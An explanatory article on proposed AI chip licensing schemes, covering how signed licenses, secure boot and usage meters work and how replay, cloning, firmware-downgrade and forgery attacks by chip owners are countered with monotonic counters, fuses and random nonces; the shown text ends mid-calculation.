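# Replay, cloning, firmware downgrade and forged licenses: attacks on AI chip licensing and the defenses against them

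## How does a licensed AI chip decide whether to run, and what is a protocol attack?

AI chip licensing is a proposed way to control who can use the processors that train and run large AI models. Under such a scheme, a chip works only while it holds a license, a small signed file that permits a stated amount of work or running time. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies another. The issuer, which signs the licenses, might be a government regulator, a chipmaker or several such bodies acting together. Researchers usually call the idea Offline Licensing because, in its basic form, a chip can check the file without a live connection to anyone.

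Interest in chip licensing comes mainly from export controls. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. An exporter needs a legal permit, also called a license, but the permit has no effect on the chip itself, so a smuggled chip works as well as a lawful one. A digital license would still control the chip after the sale. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argued that with such licenses, stolen or smuggled chips would soon become useless, and that a regulator who learned of a dangerous AI capability could halt chips by not signing new licenses. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that states may find it easier to believe each other's promises if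 they can enforce a limit on chips. From here on, "license" means the digital file and "export license" means the legal permit.

### Signatures, firmware and identity

A license is only a file, so the chip uses a digital signature to tell a real one from a fake. The issuer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The issuer computes a signature from the private key and the text of the license. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Changing one digit of the license makes the check fail, and computing the private key from the public key is not feasible in practice. The chip therefore stores only the public key, which doesn't need to be secret but must be impossible to replace.

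A valid signature proves who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. Much of the trouble with licensing arises because a copy of the message also passes the signature check, and the check doesn't show how often someone has presented the message before.

The code that checks the signature is firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its basic operation. A manufacturer can replace firmware after a sale, so licensing might reach chips already in data centers. Enforcing firmware is firmware that checks licenses and halts or slows the chip without one. An owner who could run their own version would leave out the check. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. At start-up, the chip verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's valid signature, and refuses to start if it does not. The scheme therefore uses two signing keys, the manufacturer's for firmware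 and the issuer's for licenses.

The chip also needs a device ID, a number unique to that chip. The owner must be able to read the ID to request a license for the chip, but should find it very hard to change. In device binding, the issuer writes the device ID into the license so that the file works only on that chip.

### From power-on to halt

Petrie set out to describe the simplest possible version, one that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A license in this design holds a usage allowance, the ID of the chip it is for, and a license ID that rises with each new license, all under the issuer's signature. The chip then goes through these steps:

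1. At power-on, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a license in non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents without power. Ideally the memory holds several, so that work need not stop while the owner fetches the next one.
3. The firmware compares the device ID in the license with the chip's own. It checks that the license ID is larger than the largest one already used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches both the text and the issuer's public key.
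4. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licenses and refuses to compute.
5. If one passes, the firmware records its license ID in secure storage and then adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down, one unit for each clock cycle.
7. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

In step 5, the firmware records the license before crediting it, so an owner who cuts the power between the two actions loses the license. If the order were reversed, the same power cut could leave a license that the chip had begun to spend but never marked as spent.

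The security of the license check also depends on where the issuer's public key is stored. Petrie puts it inside the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. This is convenient, but it makes the license check only as trustworthy as the firmware, because a different firmware file could contain a different issuer key or no check at all. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe a chip that holds the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. A later design by Petrie moves the checking out of firmware and into security blocks, small circuits that each verify licenses and control one part of the chip's logic.

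Petrie's specimen license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The design names no clock rate, so turning cycles into time requires an assumption. At 1.75 GHz, or 1.75 billion cycles a second,

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.75 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 571,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days.

At that rate, a chip running without pause would use about 55 licenses a year, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would use roughly 1,500 a day. Software could handle most of that traffic. The size of the allowance is a policy choice, because after an issuer stops signing, chips keep running until their unused licenses run out. A larger allowance is more convenient for lawful owners but makes it slower to stop the chips in an emergency.

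Clock cycles are a crude measure because they track how long a chip has been in use but show little about what it was doing. Petrie chose them because the aim is only to switch chips on or off, regulators can easily write rules about time, and every AI chip can already count them. Other proposals would meter energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, which are closer measures of AI work.

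In the simple version, even honest users lose the rest of their current allowance when they switch the chip off. Keeping the balance through a power cut would require memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot, and a chip may not have any to spare.

### How far the idea has got by late 2026

No AI chip on the market is publicly known to enforce an operating license of this kind. The evidence for this is decent but indirect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed published hardware proposals and classed hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, says its chips contain no kill switches. However, a literature survey cannot rule out an unannounced mechanism, and chipmakers publish little about their security features.

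Most of the proposals date from January 2024. That month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a plan for data center chips with a hardened security module that would stop the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that development would take leading firms 18 months to four years, with early firmware versions possible sooner. RAND, a US research organization, published its own scheme the same month. In Ansari's account, a chip whose license expires under that scheme falls back to 1% of its computing performance, so it still runs but is useless for serious training. Petrie then supplied the firmware details and hoped for deployment within 12 months, but there is no visible sign that this has happened.

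Many of the technologies that licensing needs already exist. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a data center chip, lists secure boot, rollback protection (which blocks a return to older firmware) and the ability to revoke keys. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the hardware features that matter most for licensing, though it is unclear how much secure memory it could spare for recording used licenses. Intel already sells licenses, under Intel On Demand, that unlock certain functions of a chip the customer owns. This is a useful precedent for how licensing could work, but weak evidence that it would be secure, because Intel's customers would gain only some extra functions by cheating, whereas a smuggler's whole investment depends on it. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access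 to the hardware.

Legislation has moved faster than engineering, but it has not focused on chip licensing. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the vote was 42 to 0 and that the bill required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), likewise describes a bill that exporters might satisfy with on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

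The fullest later text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defense bill at the end of June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data center chips that leave the United States. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic audits by people would qualify, as would a location check that uses timed messages to a trusted server. The text does not require a license that the chip itself checks. One clause adds that the section does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause does not ban such requirements, because another preserves the department's existing powers under export control law, but it makes the bill a poor basis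 for introducing operating licenses. The May 2025 version set a shorter deadline of 180 days for the main requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise.

As of early December 2026, the Act is close to passage but not yet law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded support from the House leaders of both parties for adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, then reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include the Act. Her unnamed sources spoke of minimal changes to the bills. Congress had not released the final wording, so it is unknown whether the kill-switch clause survives. Nvidia had announced that it would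 require some cloud customers outside the US to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are but involves no licenses.

Nvidia has publicly objected to going further. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written for the company, Reber argues that sound security uses layers of safeguards so that no one failure brings down a system, and that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hackers can exploit. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws and which damaged users' confidence. He also objects on grounds of consent. A phone's remote-wipe feature is optional and under the user's control, but he compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

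CNAS had argued the opposite before Reber wrote. Its plan requires no secret monitoring or back doors, applies mainly to data center chips (which excludes most of Reber's medical scanners and game consoles), and extends features that phones and servers already use. The proponents seem to have the stronger argument on secrecy, because a license expires on terms the owner can read in advance and nobody needs a hidden channel into the chip to make it stop. Reber's point about concentrated failure is harder to answer. An issuer that loses its key, suffers an outage or changes its politics could affect every chip in the scheme, and Ansari expects many states to reject that kind of leverage however well the scheme is engineered. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is already a single point of failure, since whoever holds it can sign firmware that does anything, and licensing would add another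 key of comparable importance.

### Four conditions, and the attack on each

Suppose a manufacturer shipped a chip that follows Petrie's steps, with intact circuits and a meter that counts correctly. How could it still run longer than the issuer allowed?

A licensed AI chip is running with permission if four conditions hold: the firmware in control enforces the license rules, the issuer signed the license file the chip accepted, the license was meant for that chip, and the chip had not already spent it. If a chip runs without permission, at least one of these conditions has failed. Each condition has its own attack.

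| Condition | What the chip relies on | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The license is genuine | The issuer's signature and public key | Forgery: someone other than the issuer produces a license that passes the check |
| The license is meant for this chip | The device ID | Cloning: many chips present one identity and share one license |
| The license has not been used before | The record of used license IDs | Replay: the owner presents a genuine license again after it should have stopped counting |
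| The firmware is an enforcing version | Secure boot and a minimum version | Downgrade: the owner installs older, genuinely signed firmware that does not check licenses |

Of these attacks, only forgery uses a license with a false signature. A replay uses an authentic license and succeeds because the chip's record of past events is wrong. The owner may have caused this by state restoration, which means copying the chip's stored records and later writing the old copy back. A downgrade uses firmware that the manufacturer signed, perhaps years before licensing was considered, so secure boot alone accepts it. To prevent this, the chip must also store a minimum version and refuse any firmware below it. Each attack has standard defenses, including counters that cannot decrease, fresh random challenges and one-way fuses.

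In practice, an "enforcing version" of the firmware must contain the license check and have no known bug that lets the owner bypass it. Petrie points out that a chip stays exploitable indefinitely if its minimum version still allows a vulnerable release, even after the manufacturer has published a fix. The minimum version therefore has to be higher than any release with such a bug.

Some evasions fall outside the four conditions because the chip works as designed. A smuggler can lie on the application and receive a genuine license. An owner who expects a cutoff can stockpile unspent licenses and run the chip on them for months. To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes a form of attestation, in which the chip must give the issuer signed evidence that it has used its earlier licenses before it receives more. The remedies for a false application are ordinary paperwork and inspection.

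### The owner as attacker

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from other people. With AI chip licensing, the person with the motive to break the scheme is the one who bought and runs the chip.

The owner can interfere with licensing without touching the silicon, because every license, request and firmware file passes through the chip's host computer, which the owner controls. The owner can read, copy, withhold, delay or repeat these messages. They also control the network between the chip and the issuer, any storage outside the chip, and the power supply, which they can cut at any moment. Under the model used here, they cannot alter the chip's circuits or read the secrets inside it. They also start without the issuer's or the manufacturer's private key, although they may try to steal one.

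A protocol attack stays within those limits. The attacker gives the chip messages, stored records, keys or firmware that it accepts under its own rules, without physically altering the chip. The flaw is in the rules, and the fix is usually to change them.

How hard an owner will try to defeat the licensing depends on who they are. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale from the CNAS researchers. Owners at the first level spend little on attacks and are very averse to being caught. Those at the second will spend heavily as long as they stay hidden, and those at the third spend heavily and do not care who finds out. For a company that expects inspectors, much of the deterrence comes from the risk of discovery. A military laboratory that has already smuggled its chips is at the third level, where the only protection is the scheme's technical strength.

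Physical attacks are a separate subject because they call for different skills and defenses from protocol attacks and, above all, differ in how hard they are to repeat. Probing reads signals or secrets directly from a chip's circuits, fault injection disturbs a running chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit, and meter tampering makes the chip under-count its work. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only scheme is open to such attacks and suggests partial defenses, such as comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance when they disagree. A complete assessment of chip licensing would have to include physical attacks.

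Petrie gives priority to attacks that an owner could apply at low cost to thousands of chips, and the scale of frontier training supports that choice. O'Gara and colleagues put frontier training clusters at more than 100,000 H100s. If a physical attack took a skilled technician one day per chip and never failed, one technician would need 27 years to unlock 10,000 chips and over 270 years to unlock 100,000. A large team could finish sooner, but it would cost more and in practice would still ruin some expensive hardware. If an attack only requires sending a chip the right file, then once one engineer has made it work, a script can repeat it across the whole data center overnight at almost no cost. A licensing scheme can survive losing a few dozen chips to a well-equipped laboratory, because that is too few to train a frontier model, but a working script would defeat it. Huizenga's text for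 the Chip Security Act likewise requires Commerce, when it studies stronger mechanisms, to estimate the cost of circumventing them "at-scale."

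## Can a chip be made to accept the same license twice?

A copied license passes the signature check just as the original does, so whether the chip accepts it depends on what the chip has recorded about the original. In the simplest designs, the chip relies on its own record without help from the issuer. A replay then succeeds if the chip compares license IDs incorrectly or if the owner can restore the record to an earlier state. Comparing IDs correctly is easy, but protecting the record is much harder because it must be stored in memory that the machine's owner cannot roll back.

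### The greater-than rule

A chip could keep a list of every license it has used, but the list would grow for as long as the chip worked. Petrie's design needs only one number, the largest license ID used so far, and the test is:

accept only if new ID > last used ID

A chip that has used license 12 will accept license 13, and from then on it will refuse 13 and every lower number. It would also accept 15 straight after 13, but it would then refuse 14, so an owner who loads licenses out of order loses the ones they skipped.

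O'Gara and colleagues word the rule differently. Their chip rejects any license ID lower than the one it used most recently. Under a literal reading, a chip that has just finished license 13 would accept it again, because 13 is not lower than 13. One genuine license would then run the chip forever. This is almost certainly loose wording, since they later rely on the comparison to catch reactivated licenses. But the two rules differ by only one character in the firmware, so a specification should state the rule as an inequality.

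Their license numbering also starts at zero, which can cause a smaller problem. If a new chip's record starts at zero too, the strict rule refuses the first license. A programmer who fixes this by loosening the comparison would once again let the chip accept the same license twice. Starting the license IDs at 1 avoids the problem.

### Why a signature does not protect the record

Suppose the chip keeps its last used ID in ordinary flash memory, a rewritable kind of non-volatile memory, on the same circuit board. The owner can write to that memory, so they could simply change 13 to 12. The firmware can prevent this by signing the record with a key held inside the AI chip, because the owner cannot sign an altered record. State restoration gets around the signature without altering anything:

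1. The record reads 12 and carries a valid signature. The owner copies it.
2. The chip uses license 13 and writes a new signed record that reads 13.
3. When the allowance runs out, the owner writes the old copy back.
4. The chip restarts, finds a record that reads 12 with a valid signature, and accepts license 13 again.

The signature on the old record is genuine, but it proves only that the chip once wrote the record, not that the record is the latest one. Encrypting the record doesn't help either, because the owner can restore an old copy without reading it, as long as they know when they made it. A date or serial number inside the record helps only if the chip has something outside the record to compare it with.

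Researchers on electronic cash worked through this problem long before anyone proposed licensing AI chips. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) considers a device that stores its user's credit balance. A signature stops the user from inventing a balance, but the user can still spend, restore an old signed balance, and spend again with a different merchant. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up, gives the general argument. If a user copies a machine's entire state before spending a one-time certificate and restores it afterwards, nobody who examines only that machine can tell that the certificate was spent. Better software on the same machine cannot solve this, because some part of the machine's memory has to change in a way that the user cannot reverse.

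Atallah and Li (2005), in *Enhanced Smart-card based License Management*, described the same problem with software licenses tied to a smart card. A tag computed with the card's secret key showed that the card had once approved a license, but the tag could be obsolete. They fixed this by putting a serial number in each tag and storing a boundary on the card, with every number below the boundary expired. This is very close to the greater-than rule, and it works because the user cannot access the memory where the boundary is stored.

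### What a counter must guarantee

The chip needs a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but never fall. Sarmenta and colleagues set three basic conditions for such a counter. The value must survive without power. No command or series of commands may return it to an earlier value. If several commands arrive together, the counter must behave as if it had handled them one at a time, so that two requests cannot both act on the same count.

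A license counter must prevent even the chip's owner from lowering the count, and a component called a "monotonic counter" does not necessarily do that. Thales' *Monotonic Counter Objects*, a documentation page for security devices that hold cryptographic keys, describes a counter that the device's security officer may set to a new value. That is reasonable when everyone trusts the security officer. In a data center of licensed chips, however, the administrator in that role would normally work for the owner, whom the counter is supposed to restrain.

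The usage meter needs the same protection, because an owner who can reset it doesn't need to replay a license. Ansari, drawing on RAND's analysis, notes that the H100's existing performance counters, which count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and other activity, could be adapted to licensing by adding logic that sets a maximum based on the license. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset ordinary performance counters. If the chip used one of these to measure usage under a license, the owner could keep the license from running out by resetting the counter.

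The firmware also has to handle a missing record correctly. In Sarmenta and colleagues' electronic wallet, the user gains nothing by destroying the counter, because the credits are unusable without it. The same is true of an AI chip only if its firmware halts when the record is absent or damaged. If the firmware assumed that an empty memory meant a new chip and restarted from zero, the owner could erase the record and reuse every license they had ever received.

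The license ID can be stored outside the counter. In the wallet scheme, a merchant's device raises the counter before each change to the balance, then signs the new balance together with the new count. Later merchants accept the balance only if the count signed with it matches the counter's current value, which rules out old copies. An AI chip could use the same method to protect a record of almost any size in ordinary flash, including the unused part of an allowance. Each update would use up one step of the counter.

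### Where to keep the count

The most direct defense is to keep the license count in fuses, which are bits on the chip that firmware can set but nothing can clear. The count then cannot fall, even if the firmware has a bug. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, in the same kind of counter that already stores a chip's minimum firmware version. He argues that the scheme already depends on that counter to block downgrades, so protecting license records in the same way adds no new weak point. However, spare fuses are scarce, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

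Flash has plenty of room but gives no protection by itself. O'Gara and colleagues consider it a likely place to store monotonic counters, if the design prevents anyone from lowering their values, and suggest putting standard flash inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply. They warn that flash is fairly slow to write and wears out with frequent writes. These limits are serious for a count of arithmetic operations but hardly matter for a count of licenses, because even a daily license means fewer than 2,000 writes in five years.

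Replay-protected flash, which is common in phones, adds a small controller that shares a secret key with the processor. The controller counts writes and accepts a new write only if it carries a valid tag made with the key and the current count, so an old write command fails. The processor includes a nonce in each read request so that it can detect old answers. This would suit license records well, but the AI chip would have to keep the shared key secret from the chip's owner, and the manufacturer would have to pair the two components before sale. A firmware update could not add this feature to a chip already in use with ordinary flash.

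Many servers and PCs also contain a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security chip that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. The 2006 paper by Sarmenta and colleagues describes version 1.2, which version 2.0 has since replaced. A TPM 1.2 had to support only four monotonic counters, and software could raise only one of them between restarts. In the 2008 experiments, a signed counter operation took 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a chip that starts a new license once a day. The main difficulty for an AI chip is that the TPM is a separate component and the owner controls the wires between them. The AI chip would have to check that each reply was fresh and came from one particular TPM. Otherwise the owner could replay an old reply or attach a different TPM with a lower count.

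The virtual counters in the 2006 paper are a way of making one small trusted component do the work of many counters. The paper offers two constructions:

- In the log-based version, a virtual counter's value is whatever the TPM's physical counter read when somebody last raised that virtual counter. The host computer keeps a signed log of every increase. To check that a value is current, a verifier goes through the log from that point to the present and confirms that no later entry concerns the same virtual counter. This worked with TPM 1.2, but the log has no maximum length.
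- In the hash-tree version, ordinary memory holds all the counters, and the TPM keeps a single short number computed from all of them. A change to any counter changes that number, so the TPM can detect an old copy of any of them. With room for 2³² counters (about 4.3 billion), each operation needs just 32 intermediate values of 20 bytes, or 640 bytes in all. This version required a new TPM command.

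*Hashtree Plugin for Virtual Monotonic Counters* (Tate, 2012) describes a later implementation of the tree in which the number of counters can grow as needed. The original reason for having so many counters was to support count-limited objects, which are encrypted keys or files that work only while a particular counter is within a set range. One example is a key that its holder may use five times, which resembles a license with a usage allowance.

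A single licensed chip has little need for virtual counters, since it needs one count, not a billion. They would be more useful if one security component served all the AI chips in a server, or if several issuers each wanted a separate count. They also still require special hardware. The number at the top of the hash tree changes with every update, so it must be stored in memory that the trusted component can rewrite and the owner cannot. Existing AI chips may lack such memory.

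| Store | What prevents an old count from returning | Main drawback for licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the AI chip | Nothing can clear a set bit | Few spare bits |
| Ordinary flash | Nothing, without an enclosure or a separate counter | Open to state restoration |
| Replay-protected flash | A shared key and a write count inside the flash component | Requires suitable hardware and secure pairing |
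| TPM counter | The TPM has no command that lowers it | A separate component behind wires the owner controls |
| Virtual counters | A log or hash tree tied to one trusted value | More complex than one chip needs |

A chip might also be able to track used licenses without permanent memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes that chips keep signed records of their work, suggests that a chip could stay powered continuously and hold the records in ordinary working memory. To show that the power had never failed, the chip's software could log the time since it started or hold a password that an inspector supplied at start-up. The same memory could hold the IDs of used licenses. But a power failure would erase them, and the chip would need fresh authorization from the issuer before it could safely run again.

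### How many licenses can a set of fuses record?

A chip cannot use its fuses to store license IDs as normal binary numbers. Going from 3 to 4 in binary means changing 011 to 100, which clears two bits, and a fuse cannot be cleared once set. Fuses therefore suit unary counting, in which the firmware sets one more bit for each license and the count is the number of bits set. O'Gara and colleagues say this is probably practical only for rare events whose total stays low, such as license activations. Sixty-four fuses used this way can record only 64 licenses, whereas 64 ordinary bits can represent more than 10¹⁹ different values.

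The budget is a simple division:

fuses needed = service life ÷ license length

Daily licenses for five years need 5 × 365 = 1,825 fuses, far more than Petrie guesses might be spare. With 64 spare fuses, a chip could start a new license every 1,825 ÷ 64 ≈ 28.5 days over five years. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of about three years, which would allow a new license every 17 days with the same 64 fuses. Planning for only three years is risky because a chip with no fuses left cannot safely accept another license under this scheme, so a lawful owner would be left with a working processor that could not run.

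Longer licenses use fewer fuses but make the cutoff slower. Say a regulator discovers that 10,000 chips have gone missing and immediately stops signing licenses for them. If the chips hold no spare licenses and started their current ones on different days, they will run for another half a license term on average.

| License length | Fuses for five years | Longest a chip runs after the cutoff | Total running time left on 10,000 chips |
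|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 | 1 day | 5,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | 261 | 7 days | 35,000 chip-days |
| 28.5 days | 64 | 28.5 days | 142,500 chip-days |
| 90 days | 21 | 90 days | 450,000 chip-days |

A month is tolerable if the scheme is meant to deter smuggling, since a buyer will not pay full price for a chip that stops in four weeks. But it is a long time to wait for an emergency halt to a dangerous training run, so a regulator who wanted that ability would want either more fuses or another kind of memory.

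The division also assumes that every license runs to its end. In Petrie's simple version, the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses another license and another fuse. A chip that restarts every 10 days would use 64 fuses in 640 days, about 21 months, even if each license allowed it to run for longer. Servers restart for repairs and updates as well as power failures, so frequent restarts could easily determine how long the fuses last.

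Unary counting, in which the number of blown fuses has to reach the license's ID, needs a separate sequence of IDs for each chip, with no gaps. O'Gara and colleagues describe IDs that count up across all the licenses issued to one chip operator, so the IDs that any one chip receives have gaps. A chip that stores the ID as a number can handle these gaps, because it only checks that the new ID is greater than the stored one. But with unary counting, an operator with 10,000 chips would exhaust every fuse bank almost immediately.

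Counting restarts instead of licenses could make the fuses last longer. At each start-up the chip would set one fuse and then accept only licenses marked for that start-up number. While the power stayed on, it could track used licenses in internal working memory, which the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. A power cut would erase that memory, but the next start-up would have a new number, so every old license would fail. A chip with 64 fuses could then use daily licenses for as long as it restarted no more than 64 times. However, a restart would make any unused licenses worthless, and an owner without a network connection would need a batch prepared in advance for the next start-up.

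### What happens when the power fails?

Petrie's firmware records a license as used before crediting its allowance, so a power cut between the two steps wastes the license. If the firmware credited the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the license was recorded as used, then use it again.

The owner's gain from a replay would depend on the length of the gap between enabling the chip and recording the license as used. With a gap of one millisecond, each replay would require a restart and yield only a millisecond of computing, which nobody would bother with. But an owner who could block writes to external memory would extend the gap to the whole length of the license. After sending the write command, the firmware should therefore read the record back and enable the chip only if the new value is there. This is straightforward when the record consists of fuses on the same chip.

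In Petrie's version, recording first adds very little to what an honest owner could lose. The meter's contents disappear at power-off anyway, so a power cut one second after the license starts wastes just as much as a cut between the two steps.

Losing the rest of a license is a bigger nuisance. If the power fails at the end of the second day of a 28.5-day license, the owner loses more than 26 days. The issuer could sign a replacement. When licenses only switch approved chips on, this gives the owner nothing they would not soon have received anyway. But if licenses ration the total amount of work, the owner could use nearly all of one, cut the power, and claim that it failed on the second day.

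To keep the remainder, the chip must save a number that changes constantly. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several methods for such counters. The chip could hold the count in fast working memory and use a capacitor, a component that stores a little charge, to power one last write to flash when the supply fails. It could also save the count at intervals, such as once an hour, but without the capacitor an owner could run for 59 minutes, cut the power, and restart with none of that time counted. The chip can prevent this by adding a full hour to the recorded use every time it starts. An attacker then gains nothing by cutting the power, and an honest owner loses at most an hour per restart.

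A chip that saves a balance must also keep the last used ID and the amount left consistent with each other. Atallah and Li addressed a harder case, in which a user moves a license between two smart cards and may pull one out halfway, leaving the license on both cards or neither. In their solution, the cards make the changes in working memory first and write them permanently only when both have committed. A single AI chip can use a simpler method, storing the ID and the balance in one record. A single write then updates both, and a power cut leaves either the old state or the new one.

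This works only if the write cannot stop halfway. Sarmenta and colleagues had to assume this for their hash tree. They noted that the TPM 1.2 specification did not guarantee it for the TPM's permanent memory in general, although extra internal hardware could make a half-finished write very unlikely. If a license counter is stored as a binary number, a half-finished write might make it read lower than before. Unary fuses are safer in this respect because an interrupted step affects only one bit and leaves all the earlier bits set.

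### Saving licenses for later

Even a perfect counter doesn't prevent stockpiling, which, unlike a replay, uses each license only once and in the right order. Licenses 41, 42 and 43 all pass the greater-than test, whether the issuer signed them yesterday or last year.

An owner can stockpile licenses without forgery or technical skill. Suppose an issuer sends a one-day license for each chip every day, and the owner runs the chips only on alternate days. After a year the owner holds about 180 unused licenses per chip, enough for six months of continuous work. The issuer cannot cancel them by signing a license with a higher ID, because the chip's counter moves only when somebody loads a license, and the owner can leave the new one unloaded until the old ones are used up.

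This matters most when licensing is meant to stop chips in an emergency, as what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a "controllable pause button". A stockpile of licenses delays the pause until it runs out, and the owners most likely to prepare one are those who expect a pause and intend to ignore it.

Besides the attested proof of use that Petrie proposes, an issuer could rely on an expiry date. O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock on the chip, so that the chip can refuse to activate a license after that date. The clock has to keep running while the chip is off, so it needs a protected battery, and it must resist an owner who tries to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. They suggest calibrating the clock continuously for changes in temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's licensing keys if the sensors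 report something abnormal. This requires a lot of hardware for one purpose, and a firmware update could not add any of it to existing chips.

Even with a trustworthy clock, an issuer would have to allow some spare licenses so that a lawful data center doesn't stop whenever its connection fails. The issuer cannot tell an honest reserve from a small stockpile, because both consist of the same files, so it can only limit the number of spares. If each chip may hold two spare 28.5-day licenses besides the one in use, it could run for up to 85 days after the issuer stopped signing, without its owner breaking any rule.

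## Does a fresh random challenge from the chip stop replay?

A counter stops replay only if the chip has permanent memory that its owner cannot roll back, and existing chips may have little of it to spare. Petrie suggested that a chip without suitable memory could instead create a usage request at start-up that contains random data. The owner would pass the request to the regulator, which would sign it immediately if it had already approved the chip. The chip needs no record of old licenses, because none of them contains the right random data. This stops replay if the random numbers are sound and the chip discards each one after use, but the chip cannot start without an answer from the regulator.

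### Challenge and response

The random data is a nonce, a value that the chip uses once. Heninger (2025), in *Applied Cryptography*, a university lecture course, lists random nonces among the basic parts of a secure protocol, as the protection against replay. For a licensed chip, the exchange would go like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce and keeps it in its internal working memory.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the issuer, over a network or by any other route.
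3. The issuer decides whether the chip may run. If so, it signs a license that contains the nonce and a usage allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature and compares the nonce in the license with the one in its memory.
5. If both are right, the chip deletes the nonce and adds the allowance to its meter.

A second attempt with the same license fails at step 4, because the chip no longer holds that nonce. State restoration doesn't help the owner either, because the record of which nonce the chip expects is kept only inside the chip. A power cut erases the nonce, and the chip generates a different one when it restarts. Keeping the nonce in ordinary flash would save an honest owner from repeating the request after a power cut, but it would open the chip to state restoration again.

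The nonce also gives the chip some evidence of when the issuer signed a license, even without a real-time clock. A matching license proves that the issuer signed it after the chip generated the nonce, but if the chip has been waiting for three weeks, the license could be almost three weeks old. To limit this, the chip could discard an unanswered nonce after a certain number of clock cycles.

### Thousands of separate checks

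*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building this exchange into the hardware. The design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with a random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, and its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises by a set amount with each valid license, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops the piece of logic it controls, which might do addition or send data packets left or right. Each piece is simple, but the chip cannot compute correctly without it.

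Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown building with no internet connection, but the chip's license will still run out.

The blocks in the main design hold no secrets. The manufacturer builds the issuer's public key into the circuit, so an owner who scans the chip learns nothing that would help forge a license. The controller that collects the nonces and delivers the licenses needs little protection, because each block checks what it receives. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The design exists only on paper so far, and Petrie expects such chips to take years to build and longer to displace older ones.

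Having so many blocks mainly protects against physical attacks, since someone who disables one circuit still has to disable thousands more. It helps much less against a protocol attack, because if all the blocks share a flaw in how they handle nonces, a method that works on one will work on the rest.

### How likely is an accidental match?

In the basic design, a license names a nonce rather than a chip, and every block checks signatures with the same public key or keys. If two nonces happened to be equal, a license for one would also work for the other. Petrie uses nonces of 128 bits, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A footnote then estimates how many licenses an issuer would sign in five years:

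10³ blocks per chip × 10⁶ chips × 2 licenses per block per day × 5 years × 365 days

Petrie gives the result as 36 × 10¹², but these factors multiply to 3.65 × 10¹². The larger figure fits a chip with 10,000 blocks, which Petrie uses elsewhere, so the first factor may be wrong. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, because the chance that one new nonce matches an earlier license is about 10⁻²⁶ with 1,000 blocks per chip and about 10⁻²⁵ with 10,000.

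That is the chance for a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. Suppose an attacker has collected every license from the larger estimate and controls all million chips, each with 10,000 blocks. Every block produces a new nonce every second for five years. This makes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ attempts, so the expected number of matches is

1.6 × 10¹⁸ × 1.07 × 10⁻²⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

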